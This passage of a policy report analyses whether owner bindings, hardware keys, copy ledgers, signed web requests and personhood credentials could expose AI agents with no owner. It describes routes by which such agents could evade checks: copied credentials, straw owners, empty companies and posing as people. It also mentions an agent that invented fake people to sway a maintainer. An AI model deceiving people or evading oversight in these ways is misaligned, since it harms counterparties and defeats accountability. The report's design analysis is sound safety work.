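For this reason, many proposals focus on high-stakes transactions. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) thought identifiers were most warranted where an AI system could have a large effect on the world, for instance by making payments or contacting real people. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu compare this with the rules for humans, who need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. Arbel and colleagues offer a lighter version of their scheme that would cover areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

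Narrower checks would spare most owned agents that lack a binding. They could still catch ownerless agents if they covered something an agent needs, such as computing power or a way to get paid. An agent that cannot rent a server will struggle to keep running, even if it can read every website.

However, somebody has to start refusing agents that have no binding. An organisation can adopt this rule immediately, without waiting for anyone else, as *Law at the Speed of AI* says. But a shop that did so today would turn away almost every agent and lose their owners' business to competitors. Owners also have little reason to register agents while few shops ask for a binding.

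Hadfield's duty to verify would break this deadlock by requiring every shop to start checking at the same time. Arbel and colleagues would put duties on both sides and suggest making businesses jointly liable if they fail to check. They expect the check to take only 100 to 300 milliseconds.

Even a compulsory rule could be too strict. Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu warn that tight limits on agents' access to payment systems could drive agents to less regulated systems. Some of the agents that moved would have owners, and their business would help sustain markets where ownerless agents could trade without a binding.

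## Whether an ownerless agent could hold a valid binding

Refusing every agent without a binding stops ownerless agents only if they cannot get one. Forgery is the easiest route to block. Anyone can create a key and sign a credential with it, but a shop that accepts credentials only from issuers it already trusts will reject it. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), a draft design for agent "passports", normally puts self-issued passports on the lowest of five trust levels.

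An ownerless agent is more likely to pass with a genuine credential. This could happen in five ways:

- The owner died, dissolved or left, and the binding went stale.
- The agent is a copy of an owned agent and took the credential with it.
- Somebody registered the agent with a stolen identity.
- A straw owner, meaning a person or company that lends its name to an agent it does not direct, registered the agent for money.
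- A company registered the agent, but no human is active in the company.

Technical measures can do a lot about stale and copied credentials, because these were correct when the issuer granted them. With a stolen identity, a straw owner or an empty company, the registration itself contains the wrong name, and stronger cryptography would not correct it.

### Tying a credential to one machine

A credential and most of an agent are data, so both can be copied. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) points out that copying an agent's directory to two servers leaves the same identifier on both, so the identifier cannot show which copy is authorised. Otsuka and colleagues warn that hundreds of copies could present one credential at once, for instance to swing a vote among agents. If the agent's directory also contains the signing key, every copy can sign too.

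The usual answer is to keep the key in hardware. Drake (2026), in *Agent Identity Registry System*, sets out a strict version in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards. The draft has no official standing so far. At its highest level, it works like this:

1. The agent's computer contains a security chip, and the chip's manufacturer has certified it. A registrar, which is a company that enrols agents, checks the certificate.
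2. The registrar sends a secret that only this chip can decrypt. The chip creates a signing key that never leaves it.
3. The registry confirms that no other identity has ever used the chip. Each chip can support only one identity, permanently.
4. When the agent wants to use a service, it signs a fresh challenge and receives a token. Drake suggests that tokens should last about five minutes.
5. The agent also signs each request, so a thief who has the token but not the key cannot use it.

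A copy on another computer has no chip with the right key, so it can't get a token. But the chip can't identify which program sent a signing request, so a copy that stays in contact with the original machine might still get its requests signed there. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that secure hardware makes copying harder but doesn't prevent it. Many agents also run on rented servers with virtual chips. Drake ranks virtual chips at a lower level because a cloud operator can create any number of them.

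None of this requires an owner. In Drake's design, human operators are "accommodated but not required", and their contact details stay out of the agent's record. The identity never expires, and only someone with the agent's key can retire it. The dead translator's agent could hold a top-level identity for as long as its chip worked. Drake's draft therefore provides a strong agent identifier, but a separate credential would have to name the owner.

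The five-minute tokens also don't reveal that an owner has died. They limit what a thief can do with a stolen token, but the agent can keep obtaining new ones indefinitely without a human. A short lifetime exposes a stale binding only if the agent can't renew the credential on its own.

### Binding Agent ID

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that makes the owner's face part of the agent's proof. The device stores a scan of the owner's face as a list of measurements in the agent's configuration file. An approved institution then checks the owner's identity. The owner proves to a program on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers, that this check took place, without revealing their name.

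Finally, the owner registers the agent on the blockchain. The entry contains the address of the owner's record, digital fingerprints of the agent's program and configuration, and a status such as "running" or "stopped".

When the agent deals with a shop, it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the shop verify a statement without seeing the private data behind it. The proof covers three things:

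1. A new scan of the owner's face matches the stored one.
2. The agent's configuration matches the registered fingerprint.
3. The registered program carried out each step of the agent's work, in the right order.

The shop also checks a credential signed by the owner, which states what the agent may do and until when.

For the face check, software turns each scan into a list of 128 numbers and compares the lists:

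(new · stored) / (|new| × |stored|) ≥ threshold

The left side is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It gets closer to 1 the more alike they are.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype and measured its speed on a computer with an Apple M1 chip. The face proof took 15 seconds to produce and the configuration proof 31 seconds. Three steps of work then took 38 to 40 seconds each, for a total of almost three minutes. Checking each proof took 14 to 93 milliseconds. Registering an agent used about 508,000 gas (the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation), roughly 24 times as much as a simple payment.

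These delays might be acceptable for a large purchase, but hardly for an agent that makes hundreds of small requests. The tests also measured only cost and speed, and nobody tried to get an impostor past the checks.

An attacker would probably start with the face check. The formula shows that two lists of numbers match, but not that a living person was in front of the camera, and the agent keeps one of the lists in its own files. The check is therefore little evidence of a living owner unless trusted hardware certifies the new scan. With such hardware, the design would address stale bindings, because a dead owner cannot provide a new scan. The owner might still die during a long session without invalidating the proof, since it relies on the scan made at the start.

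A thief cannot run a different program under the agent's name, because altered code would change the program's fingerprint. An exact copy has the same fingerprint, however, so the fingerprint cannot be used to detect copying.

### Keeping track of copies

An owned agent may have a legitimate reason to copy itself, such as splitting up a large job, and its copies need credentials too. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes giving each derived agent a new identity and new keys, and leaving out its parent's credentials by default. The registry then has to set each new agent's permissions.

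Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, show how copying an agent's permissions can defeat a spending limit. Suppose an agent may spend 100 units and makes two copies. If each copy inherits the same permission, neither exceeds the limit, but together they can spend 200. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents that extend themselves, gives a copy permissions no wider than those of its source, but that rule alone would not prevent the doubling.

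Zhu and Wang's solution is a ledger that the agents cannot alter:

1. The ledger gives each version of an agent its own number, one recorded parent and a fixed allowance.
2. When an agent splits, the ledger retires the parent and divides its unspent allowance among the copies. This happens in a single step, so the parent and its copies are never active together.
3. When somebody revokes an agent's authority, all its descendants lose whatever authority they got from it. A copy that was offline loses it at the next checkpoint.
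4. An old version restored from a backup gets a new number and does not recover authority that it had already spent or lost.

If the translator's family found her agent and had its authority revoked, every recorded copy would lose its authority too. A copy could continue only if an independent source, such as a new owner, granted it new authority.

Zhu and Wang's prototype made the expected decision in all 32 test cases, each run in two ways. A separate checking program accepted the 64 resulting records and rejected all 28 deliberately falsified records. But the guarantees cover only actions that pass through a registered checkpoint, and the prototype does not verify who is calling it.

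An agent that secretly copies itself would not record the copy in the ledger. If the original's key is locked in hardware, the copy has no valid credential and fails the check, so the argument holds. If the key is an ordinary file, the copy can pose as the original, and the ledger would show only one agent.

### Thirty days after the owner's death

Suppose the translator's credential lasts 30 days, and only she can renew it, with a face scan on a trusted device. If she dies the day she renews it, it stays valid for another 30 days, and if she dies 20 days after renewing it, it stays valid for another 10. On average, a credential of this kind stays valid for 15 days after its owner dies.

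Until then, every check succeeds. If the agent accepts two jobs a day at €100 each, it could take on up to 60 jobs after her death, worth €6,000 in total, or about 30 jobs worth €3,000 on average. Clients who paid in advance for bad translations would have to claim against her estate. An agent with access to a company's bank account could do far more damage in the same time.

The lapse does not cancel existing deals either. If the agent pays for a year of server time on day 29, it can run until day 394 unless the host checks again.

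Living owners will sometimes forget to renew. This example assumes 1,000,000 owned agents with 30-day credentials, a 1% rate of missed renewals, and three days to fix each lapse. In each 30-day period, about 10,000 legitimate agents would stop for three days. Over a year, an owner would have about an 11% chance of at least one lapse.

| Credential lasts | Longest time it outlives the owner | Forgotten renewals per year | Legitimate agents stopped at any moment | Highest possible coverage |
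|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | about 521,000 | about 4,300 | 99.57% |
| 30 days | 30 days | about 122,000 | about 1,000 | 99.9% |
| 90 days | 90 days | about 41,000 | about 330 | 99.97% |
| 365 days | 365 days | about 10,000 | about 80 | 99.99% |

The exclusion premise therefore conflicts with the coverage premise. Short-lived credentials expose dead owners' agents sooner, but they leave more legitimate agents without a valid binding. In the earlier example, 10 of the million agents were ownerless. Even if 30-day credentials left all 10 without a valid binding, about 1,000 agents whose owners forgot to renew would also lack one, and only about 1% of alarms would be correct.

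Reminders would ease the conflict while giving a dead owner's agent less extra time than longer credentials would. Suppose owners get a reminder and a week's grace, and nine out of ten forgetful owners respond in time. The number of legitimate agents stopped per period would fall from 10,000 to 1,000, and a dead owner's agent would pass for only seven more days. The example passport in Sharif's draft is valid for three months, so a dead owner's agent could pass for up to that long.

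Renewal by face scan would also make stolen identities harder to use. A thief who registered an agent with somebody else's passport would have to pass a scan for that person's face again every month.

### Ending a binding early

An issuer can also revoke a credential before it expires. Sharif says a shop can find out by checking a revocation list or by subscribing to the issuer's revocation notices. High-security systems typically use both. A shop that does neither may accept a revoked passport, because Sharif also wants passports to be verifiable offline. Only the highest of the draft's five trust levels requires a revocation check.

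Revocation depends on somebody reporting a problem. A victim of identity theft may complain, and a company may report an agent that a former employee left running. The translator's family does not know that her agent exists, so nobody asks the issuer to revoke its credential.

The registry could check official death records instead, but it would need a way to handle mistakes and false reports. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (Hu and Long, 2026) proposes one as part of a speculative design for agents that carry out a dead person's wishes. Anyone can report a death by putting down a deposit. Evidence then accumulates from official registries, witnesses and how long the person has been silent. Stronger evidence shortens the time allowed for objections, and any authenticated sign of life overrides the claim.

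Hu and Long use this procedure to start an agent, but a registry could use it to suspend one. The weak point would be the sign of life, because an agent with its owner's passwords might be able to supply one itself. A login should therefore not be enough.

*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes an imagined standard from 2035 that passes a dead owner's agents to an heir, and ways it could be abused. Thieves could forge a death report to take over a living person's agents. Someone could also suppress a genuine report, so that an agent whose owner has died still appears to have a living one.

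Thieves would have less to gain if the registry only suspended the binding, because nobody would receive the agent. A false report could still disable a competitor's agent for a few days.

### What the shop and the registry can see

Hadfield and colleagues propose registry identifiers called pairwise pseudonymous identifiers. "Pairwise", a term from login systems, means that each service receives a different identifier, as in the Chinese system. Hadfield and colleagues compare the identifier to a number plate, which means little to other drivers but lets an authority find the owner.

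A shop that chose to check an agent's identifier could confirm only that it exists, or could ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile. The profile might include the model the agent uses, what it is allowed to do, who authorised it and who owns it. A neutral third party could keep the sensitive details and release them only through legal process if the agent caused harm.

Confirming that the identifier exists would not reveal that the translator's agent has no owner, because an identifier can outlast its owner. Hadfield and colleagues want the system to track agents that split, copy themselves or merge, whether they last 20 milliseconds or 20 years, but they do not say how often an owner would have to renew a registration. The registry could add an expiry date, and the shop would then also have to check that the registration is current.

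The privacy protection also makes straw owners harder for shops to notice. If one person registers 5,000 agents and each visits a different shop, the shops see 5,000 unrelated identifiers. Only the registry can see that they all lead to the same person, so it would have to look for such patterns.

### Straw owners and empty companies

Hu and Fangting end their scenario with an agent that obeys every rule. It buys identity credentials, hires people to pass the face scans and sets up an empty decentralised autonomous organisation (one run by programs on a blockchain) as its supposed governing body. When its real owner dies, the agent in effect inherits itself, and a voice in the story reports being unable to arrange a meeting with the owner.

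This is fiction, and it assumes a very capable agent, but Hu and Fangting identify a real difficulty. The more a verified identity allows its holder to do, the more valuable a fake one becomes.

Banks already face a version of this problem when criminals pay people, known as "money mules", for the use of their bank accounts. The mule passes the bank's identity check because the mule is a real person with real documents. Investigators can trace the account to the mule, who may be prosecuted, but the recruiter is often harder to find. A monthly face scan would not stop a mule who is willing to take it.

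A binding to a company is only as informative as the company's own registration, which can also hide the people behind it. For the 2012 study *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers and emailed more than 3,700 firms that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Some countries have tightened their rules since then. Britain, for example, began requiring new company directors to verify their identity in November 2025.

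A company might even have no people left in it. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, argued in 2014 that somebody could set up a limited liability company, sign an agreement that makes the company follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its only member. The company could still own property and sign contracts. A model law that many American states have adopted would normally dissolve a company after 90 days without members, so the plan depends on avoiding that rule. No court appears to have tested the plan.

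An agent registered to such a company would have a valid binding to a real legal entity. A court could seize the company's assets, but if the company had none, there would be nobody else to pursue. A registry could guard against this by requiring every company to name a living person who renews the binding and answers for the agent. The same rule could apply to companies designed to be run by AI.

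An agent with a straw owner passes every check, so the scheme fails to detect it as ownerless, but the scheme may still make someone answerable for it. If whoever registers an agent is legally responsible for it, the straw owner is its owner in the legal sense, even without directing it. A court could order the straw owner to withdraw the binding, or order the registry to revoke it, even if the straw owner cannot control the software.

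Compensation would be harder to obtain, because somebody who lends their name for €50 probably cannot pay for a €50,000 fraud. Registries could require a deposit or insurance from anyone who registers many agents, and limit how many a person can register without either. Monthly renewal would also help, because the agent would need the straw owner's cooperation each time and would have to find a replacement if that person was caught, backed out or died.

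The law would also have to decide how liable people are when they did not understand what they were signing. Suppose a scammer persuades a pensioner to have his face scanned for a prize, then registers an agent in the pensioner's name. Holding the pensioner fully liable would punish a victim, but if ignorance were always a defence, paid straw owners would claim it too.

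## Who would check, and how they would know it is an agent

The third premise, checking, depends on recognizing that the visitor is an agent. A shop that mistakes an agent for a person has no reason to ask who owns it, so the shop won't notice a missing binding, however good the registry is.

The AI Security Institute's agent invented several people to win over a software maintainer. It only needed the maintainer to believe that these people were real, so it could do this without a forged credential.

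An agent can also pass for ordinary software. Search-engine crawlers, price trackers and other simple programs visit websites all day. If an agent writes a short script to fetch some pages, the website receives only the script's requests, and its operator cannot tell that an agent is behind them.

### How a website verifies an agent that identifies itself

Websites have long had to rely on weak evidence about automated visitors, and *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes the problems with it. Programs send websites a short description of themselves, but they can write anything in it. An agent that uses the Chromium browser may even need to describe itself as Chromium so that pages display properly. A website can check the visitor's internet address instead, but many agents run on rented cloud servers, so the address may identify only the cloud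 company.

Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Their remedy, known as Web Bot Auth, is for agents to sign their requests. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force has taken it up, but Meunier and Major's text of September 2026 is still a draft. Suppose the agent looking for walking boots comes from a company that uses this method:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. It publishes the public key in a directory at a fixed place on its website and lets its agents sign with the private one.
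2. The agent asks the boot shop for a page and adds three items to its request. These are the address of the company's directory, the details of the signature (what it covers, when it expires and which key made it) and the signature itself.
3. If the shop has not met this company's agents before, it fetches the directory over a secure connection and looks for the right key.
4. The shop checks the signature against the key. If they match, it applies whatever rule it has for that company's agents, such as admitting them, limiting them or blocking them.

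The signature has to cover the shop's web address, so nobody can reuse it at another shop, but it doesn't have to cover the particular page. If it doesn't, anyone who intercepts the request could use the signature for other pages at the same shop until it expires, so Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. A small shop wouldn't have to build any of this, because a company that handles its web traffic could check the signatures.

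This gives the shop an agent identifier but no owner binding. Meunier and Major write that a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent". They define the user who directs the agent as either a human or "another system". They also advise against tying a key to a particular person, because websites could use it to track that person. An owner binding would therefore have to be sent separately. The protocol allows this, since an agent can attach further information to its request and sign that too.

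An ownerless agent could use Web Bot Auth honestly. It would need a web address to publish its key, and a domain name costs only a few euros a year. If websites blocked that address, it could set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. The dead translator's agent could keep signing requests through her website until the domain expired.

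### What a missing signature tells the website

According to Meunier and Major, a website that receives an unsigned request "has learned nothing about the sender". Most web requests are unsigned, and the sender could be a person, a program or an agent hiding what it is. Meunier and Major add that their protocol gives websites no grounds for treating unsigned requests differently.

In the earlier example of a million agents, a missing binding became a useful alarm once coverage was high enough. The same may not happen on a website as more agents sign, because websites also have human visitors, who don't sign their requests and have no owner to name.

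Suppose a website has 1,000,000 visitors: 900,000 people, 99,990 owned agents and 10 ownerless ones. Assume that 99.99% of the owned agents sign their requests, none of the ownerless ones do, and every signed request also carries an owner binding. About 10 owned agents, 10 ownerless agents and 900,000 people then arrive without a signature, so only about one unsigned visitor in 90,000 is an ownerless agent. That figure would barely change if every owned agent signed, so getting more of them to sign does not help until the website can tell agents from people.

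The website could ask unsigned visitors to sign. Web Bot Auth has a standard way to do this, in which the website refuses the request and tells the software what to sign before it tries again. An honest agent could comply, but ordinary browsers can't sign, so a website that asked everyone would shut out its human visitors. It would have to ask only visitors whose behaviour already looked automated, and it would need a way to detect that behaviour.

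Cloudflare's traffic figures for July 2026 do not show how many agents go unnoticed. Most of the traffic is non-human, but that includes crawlers and other ordinary software. The 1,700% growth in requests from AI agents does not show their share of traffic, since an 18-fold rise could take them from 0.1% of requests to 1.8%. Requests are also a poor measure of the number of agents, because a single agent comparing prices may send hundreds. A network can count traffic as automated only when it recognises it as such, so an agent that passes for a person is probably counted as one.

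### What the AI AGENT Act would require of platforms

A large platform could avoid some of this guesswork by giving agents a separate entry point. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act would require the largest platforms to do so. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* calls it the first federal bill on the power of AI agents. The bill is mainly meant to protect competition by stopping large platforms from blocking independent agents that shop or manage accounts for the platforms' customers.

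The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), which Warner released as a draft on 29 June 2026, would cover consumer platforms that had more than 50 million American customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Before an agent could use the new entrance, its provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC could let providers vouch for themselves when they register. The FTC or a recognised certifier would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration, but the draft is unclear about whether the provider's agents must wait for the result. People who run an agent only for themselves count as providers, so an OpenClaw user would have to register too.

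The agent would also need a link to a human user, who must expressly authorise it within set limits and be able to withdraw that authority easily. The FTC would write rules to make the agent's requests verifiable, and the government's standards agency would find or develop ways to check an agent's identity, registration and authority. The draft requires proof that a user authorised the agent but does not require anyone to check who that user is, so a pseudonymous account might be enough. This is looser than the requirement CyberScoop reported, which was that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity.

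A platform could refuse an agent on these grounds:

- Its provider has not registered.
- It repeatedly facilitates fraud or malicious activity.
- The customer has withdrawn consent.
- It does not meet privacy or security standards that the platform has filed with the FTC.

A platform that refused on the last ground would have to explain why to both the provider and the FTC and give the provider time to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days. The provider could appeal. Platforms could also charge or limit agents that make too many requests. The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a product's price thousands of times an hour.

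The argument from missing bindings needs platforms to refuse agents that lack them. The first ground comes close, but it lets platforms refuse unregistered agents without requiring them to. The draft also targets a different problem. Senator Warner's office says registration is meant to protect against malicious apps that pose as helpful ones, like the personality quiz through which Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook users' data.

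The bill would barely apply to an agent with no provider. Its definition excludes agents that no user has authorised, so such an agent would have no right to use the access route for agents, and a platform could refuse it there. But the agent could still open a browser and use the platform as a person does. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address agents that control a user's browser and deal with the platform "as" the user.

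An abandoned agent might not even need to do that. The translator would have counted as both the user and the provider of her agent, so nobody would withdraw her consent after she died. The draft also sets no expiry date for registrations, although the FTC could add one in its rules.

Warner formally introduced the bill on 21 July 2026 as S. 5051. The U.S. Senate record lists no other sponsor and shows that the bill went to the Commerce Committee the same day. It does not appear to have advanced since. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027, so Warner will probably have to introduce it again. The subject will probably come up again in any case. Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported in November that Senate Democrats were debating how to set up guardrails for AI quickly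 in the next Congress.

### Model providers and open weights

The company that runs an agent's language model can recognise an agent much more easily than a website can. The agent's software sends the model the agent's goal, a list of the tools it can use and the result of each action, and few human users would type anything like that. The company could therefore demand an owner binding before serving an agent, without bothering people who only want to chat.

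This check also has gaps, because an agent can use several companies' models, and one company might require a binding while another does not. MJ Rathbun used models from several companies. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball expects groups of agents to mix them too, with copies of DeepSeek and Claude working together.

A model provider also cannot check an agent that never contacts it. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with a suitable computer can download them and run the model. No model provider would check an ownerless agent that does this, even if every provider demanded bindings. The agent still has to get a computer from somewhere, which gives cloud providers and hardware sellers a chance to ask about its owner.

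Ball thinks banning open-weight models would not prevent such agents. Many people already have copies of published weights, and a ban could not reliably recall them. Ball even finds it plausible that people should want more open-weight models, to defend themselves.

### Asking people to prove that they are people

Websites could also require every visitor to show either an owner binding or evidence of being a person, so that a visitor with neither would stand out. Ball goes part of the way towards this. He wants businesses to be able to see which human an agent belongs to, and he accepts that human users will need unique identifiers too.

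Such proof does not have to reveal a name. In 2024 Steven Adler and about 30 co-authors proposed personhood credentials. An issuer, perhaps a government or a company, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have one of its credentials. The applicant keeps the credential on a phone. On request, the phone sends a website a zero-knowledge proof that the credential is valid, along with a pseudonym used only for that website, as in the Chinese system for agents. The website can detect if the same person opens a second account, but it cannot identify the person from the proof or the pseudonym.

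The main attraction of personhood credentials is that each person can get only one. An agent can quickly invent a thousand people, but it can't get a credential for any of them without a real person's help. If the software maintainer had asked for credentials, the AI Security Institute's agent would have had to recruit people to play its characters. A whistleblower could still post under a pseudonym. Ball likes this combination because readers could know that a human had created an account without knowing which human.

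The credentials would have to be extremely common before the lack of one was much evidence of an ownerless agent. The table uses the earlier example of a website with 900,000 human visitors, 10 ownerless agents and 10 owned agents that lack a binding.

| People with a credential | People without one | Share of visitors without any proof that are ownerless agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900,000 | 0.001% |
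| 90% | 90,000 | 0.01% |
| 99% | 9,000 | 0.1% |
| 99.9% | 900 | 1.1% |
| 99.99% | 90 | 9.1% |

At 99%, which would be remarkable for a voluntary scheme, the website would turn away 9,000 people to stop 10 ownerless agents. These false alarms are worse than the earlier ones because an owner whose agent has no binding can usually do the errand themselves, while someone the website won't accept as human has no such alternative.

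The credential proves that somebody once passed the issuer's check, not that a person is present. That person may since have lent the credential to an agent, sold it or died. The translator, for example, might have stored hers where her agent could use it. A face scan at every visit would help but would be much more intrusive. Straw owners are a problem here too, though an agent could get only one account per website with one borrowed credential.

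The more basic objection is that people should not need permission to speak anonymously. Even Ball, who wants an identity system, says that a society without anonymous speech "does not really have genuine freedom of expression". A personhood credential hides the speaker's name from the website, but the speaker must first show the issuer a face or a passport and trust it to keep that record separate from everything else. Some people have no documents, and others have good reason to fear the issuer, especially if it is their own government. The issuer could also withdraw someone's credential and so silence them on every website that required one.

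South Korea tried a harsher version of this from 2007, when it began requiring large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, finding that it had not meaningfully reduced illegal posts and that users had moved to foreign websites. The comparison is imperfect because the websites collected real identities, which a personhood credential would hide. But personhood checks would have a similar problem, because both people and ownerless agents could move to websites without such checks.

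It is also unclear who would issue the credentials. Ball expects an effort led by the American government to fail, partly because Americans distrust federal identification schemes. He suggests a start-up or non-profit might do it with some government help, but he does not know of one that could.

Requiring identification only for high-stakes transactions, as many proposals for agents do, avoids much of this conflict. Ball would allow anonymous social-media accounts but require identification for things such as large-scale computing and orders of synthetic DNA. This also removes most of the advantage of posing as a person. A bank or cloud provider that identifies all its customers does not have to work out which of them are agents, because an agent posing as a person would have to show documents too.

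## Missing identification among ships, drones and phone calls

Ships, drones and phone calls are already subject to identification rules similar to those proposed for agents. In each case, investigators have hoped to spot offenders by their missing identification.

| | Who must identify | Who can check | What else can reveal a silent one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | Most large ships; rules for fishing vessels vary | Anyone with a receiver or access to satellite data | Radar and satellite images |
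| Phone calls in the United States | The phone company that puts the call on the network | The phone company that delivers the call | The call itself |
| Drones in the United States | Operators of most drones | Anyone nearby can receive the signal, but only the aviation regulator can match it to an owner | Eyesight, radar and other sensors |

### Ships that go silent

Large ships carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity and position by radio. This automatic identification system, or AIS, exists to prevent collisions, but it also lets outsiders follow fishing fleets. A crew that wants to fish without permission can switch the transponder off.

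Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, looked for such switch-offs in 3.7 billion messages that fishing vessels sent between 2017 and 2019. Signals also disappear for innocent reasons, for instance when few satellites are overhead. They therefore counted a gap as a suspected switch-off only if it met four conditions:

- It lasted at least 12 hours.
- The ship was more than 50 nautical miles from shore.
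- Satellites normally received more than 10 positions per ship per day in that area.
- The ship had sent at least 14 positions in the 12 hours before the gap.

The study found 55,368 suspected switch-offs. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one, and the gaps hid up to 6% of the fleet's activity. In a test on gaps with known causes, 86% of those the method flagged were deliberate. Judging by its scores, it missed about half of the deliberate gaps, because it was designed to avoid false alarms.

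Deliberately switching off a ship's identification signal can be legal, depending on the region, the ship's size and the country where it is registered. Tuna boats often switched theirs off in waters with many pirate attacks, and trawlers probably did so to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. Off Alaska, American authorities could still follow these trawlers through a separate tracking system that crews cannot legally disable.

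In one case, a boat switched off its own transponder but left on another attached to its fishing gear. The second signal showed that the boat had met a refrigerated cargo ship and transferred its catch. Both vessels had permission for the transfer, although it looked suspicious.

Other gaps are harder to excuse, and many of them began around 200 nautical miles from shore, where a country's exclusive fishing zone usually ends. The Oyang 77 switched off its transponder nine times beside Argentina's zone before the coast guard caught it and the authorities charged it with illegal fishing. The coast guard also caught the Lu Rong Yuan Yu 668, whose transponder had gone silent twice. But Welch and colleagues could not confirm which of the 55,368 switch-offs were illegal, so the share of these ships that broke the law is unknown.

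All of these ships had been transmitting before they went silent. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (*Nature*, 2024) also counted ships that may never have transmitted. The study used image-recognition software to find ships in satellite pictures from 2017 to 2021 and compared them with transponder records. The pictures included both radar and optical images, according to Mongabay's *AI and satellite data map true scale of untracked fishing* (2024). They covered about 15% of the ocean's surface, where more than 75% of industrial activity takes place, according to a news report republished by ICSF, an organisation that supports small-scale fishers.

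Between 72% and 76% of industrial fishing vessels were missing from public tracking, as was 21% to 30% of transport and energy vessel activity. Public records had suggested that Asia and Europe had similar amounts of fishing, but the images showed that seven in ten fishing vessels were in Asia, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Study reveals 75 percent of the world’s industrial fishing vessels are hidden*.

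Many of the untracked vessels broke no rule, because the law does not require every boat to transmit. The researchers found many untracked vessels inside marine protected areas, but some of these areas allow fishing.

Only about a quarter of industrial fishing vessels were covered, in the sense used for agents, so investigators could infer little from a vessel's silence alone. They can learn more when a ship suddenly stops transmitting, because they know how it behaved before. A publisher that had often worked with the translator's agent might likewise notice if the agent's owner binding disappeared, but a new client would have no earlier record for comparison.

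### Phone calls with valid signatures

Fraudsters often make a call appear to come from somebody else's number, which is known as spoofing. American phone companies must therefore sign the calls they put on internet-based networks, unless they have an exemption. The system is called STIR/SHAKEN, after the two sets of standards behind it. FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a set of proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates phone companies, explains how it works:

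1. The caller's phone company creates a digital token containing the number to be displayed, the company's name and a grade for how much it knows about the caller. The company signs the token.
2. The token travels with the call through other companies' networks.
3. The recipient's phone company checks the signature with the matching public key. It can use the result to help decide whether to block the call or label it as suspicious.

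An A means the company knows its customer and has verified the customer's right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but has not verified that right. A C usually means it has no relationship with the caller, for instance because the call came from abroad.

Even an A attestation is weaker than an owner binding with a full identity check. The token identifies the phone company, and investigators must ask the company who the customer is. The company may not have checked the customer's identity carefully.

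TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026) reports that 54.8% of calls arrived signed, the highest share the company has recorded. TransNexus sells call-signing software and bases its figures on calls received by hundreds of phone companies that use its products. According to TNS (2026), which also sells phone security services, 85% of traffic between the largest carriers was signed in 2025, but only 17.5% of traffic between smaller ones was.

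*Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (2025) explains that a call loses its signature when it crosses older equipment, because signatures work only on internet-based links. In *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from October 2025* (2025), TransNexus suspected some providers of deliberately using older links to remove the signature that identified them. The recipient's phone company cannot easily tell these calls from honest ones that happened to take an older route.

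Agents could have the same problem. If an agent books a flight through a travel site, the site might check the agent's owner binding but not pass the proof on to the airline. The airline would then receive a booking without a binding, even though the agent had proved to the site that it had an owner.

Many illegal calls carry valid signatures. The FCC cites an estimate by Numeracle, a company that sells caller-identity services, that 48% of illegal calls have an A attestation. It also cites an American Bankers Association analysis of 12,900 calls that illegally displayed the numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers. More than half of those calls had an A or B attestation.

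In 2024, Lingo Telecom gave an A-level caller ID attestation to 3,978 spoofed calls that used an AI imitation of President Joe Biden's voice. Lingo's customer had certified its right to use the calling numbers, and Lingo accepted this without checking them.

Calls with lower grades were still more likely to be robocalls, which are automated calls that usually play a recorded message. According to TransNexus, robocalls made up 1.6% of A-graded calls in August 2026, 3.8% of B-graded calls and 7.8% of C-graded calls. The rate for C was about five times the rate for A, but more than nine in ten C-graded calls were not robocalls, and some robocalls, such as appointment reminders, are legal. The August statistics include no comparable figure for unsigned calls, so they can't be used to work out what share of unsigned calls were unwanted, let alone illegal.

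The ten companies with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls gave 71% of those signed calls an A. Phone companies earn money from the calls they carry, so they have a reason to accept doubtful customers and give them good grades. The FCC also blames vague rules about what a company must check before giving an A. A registrar paid for each agent it enrols would have a similar incentive.

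*Robocalls* (2026) describes a 2023 study that set up phone lines to receive robocalls, collected 232,723 of them over 23 months, and found that robocallers had adapted to call signing. Americans still received 44.5 billion robocalls in the first ten months of 2025, slightly more than a year earlier, according to YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Under 3.8 Billion Robocalls in October 2025* (2025). This total does not show that signing failed, because there might have been even more robocalls without it.

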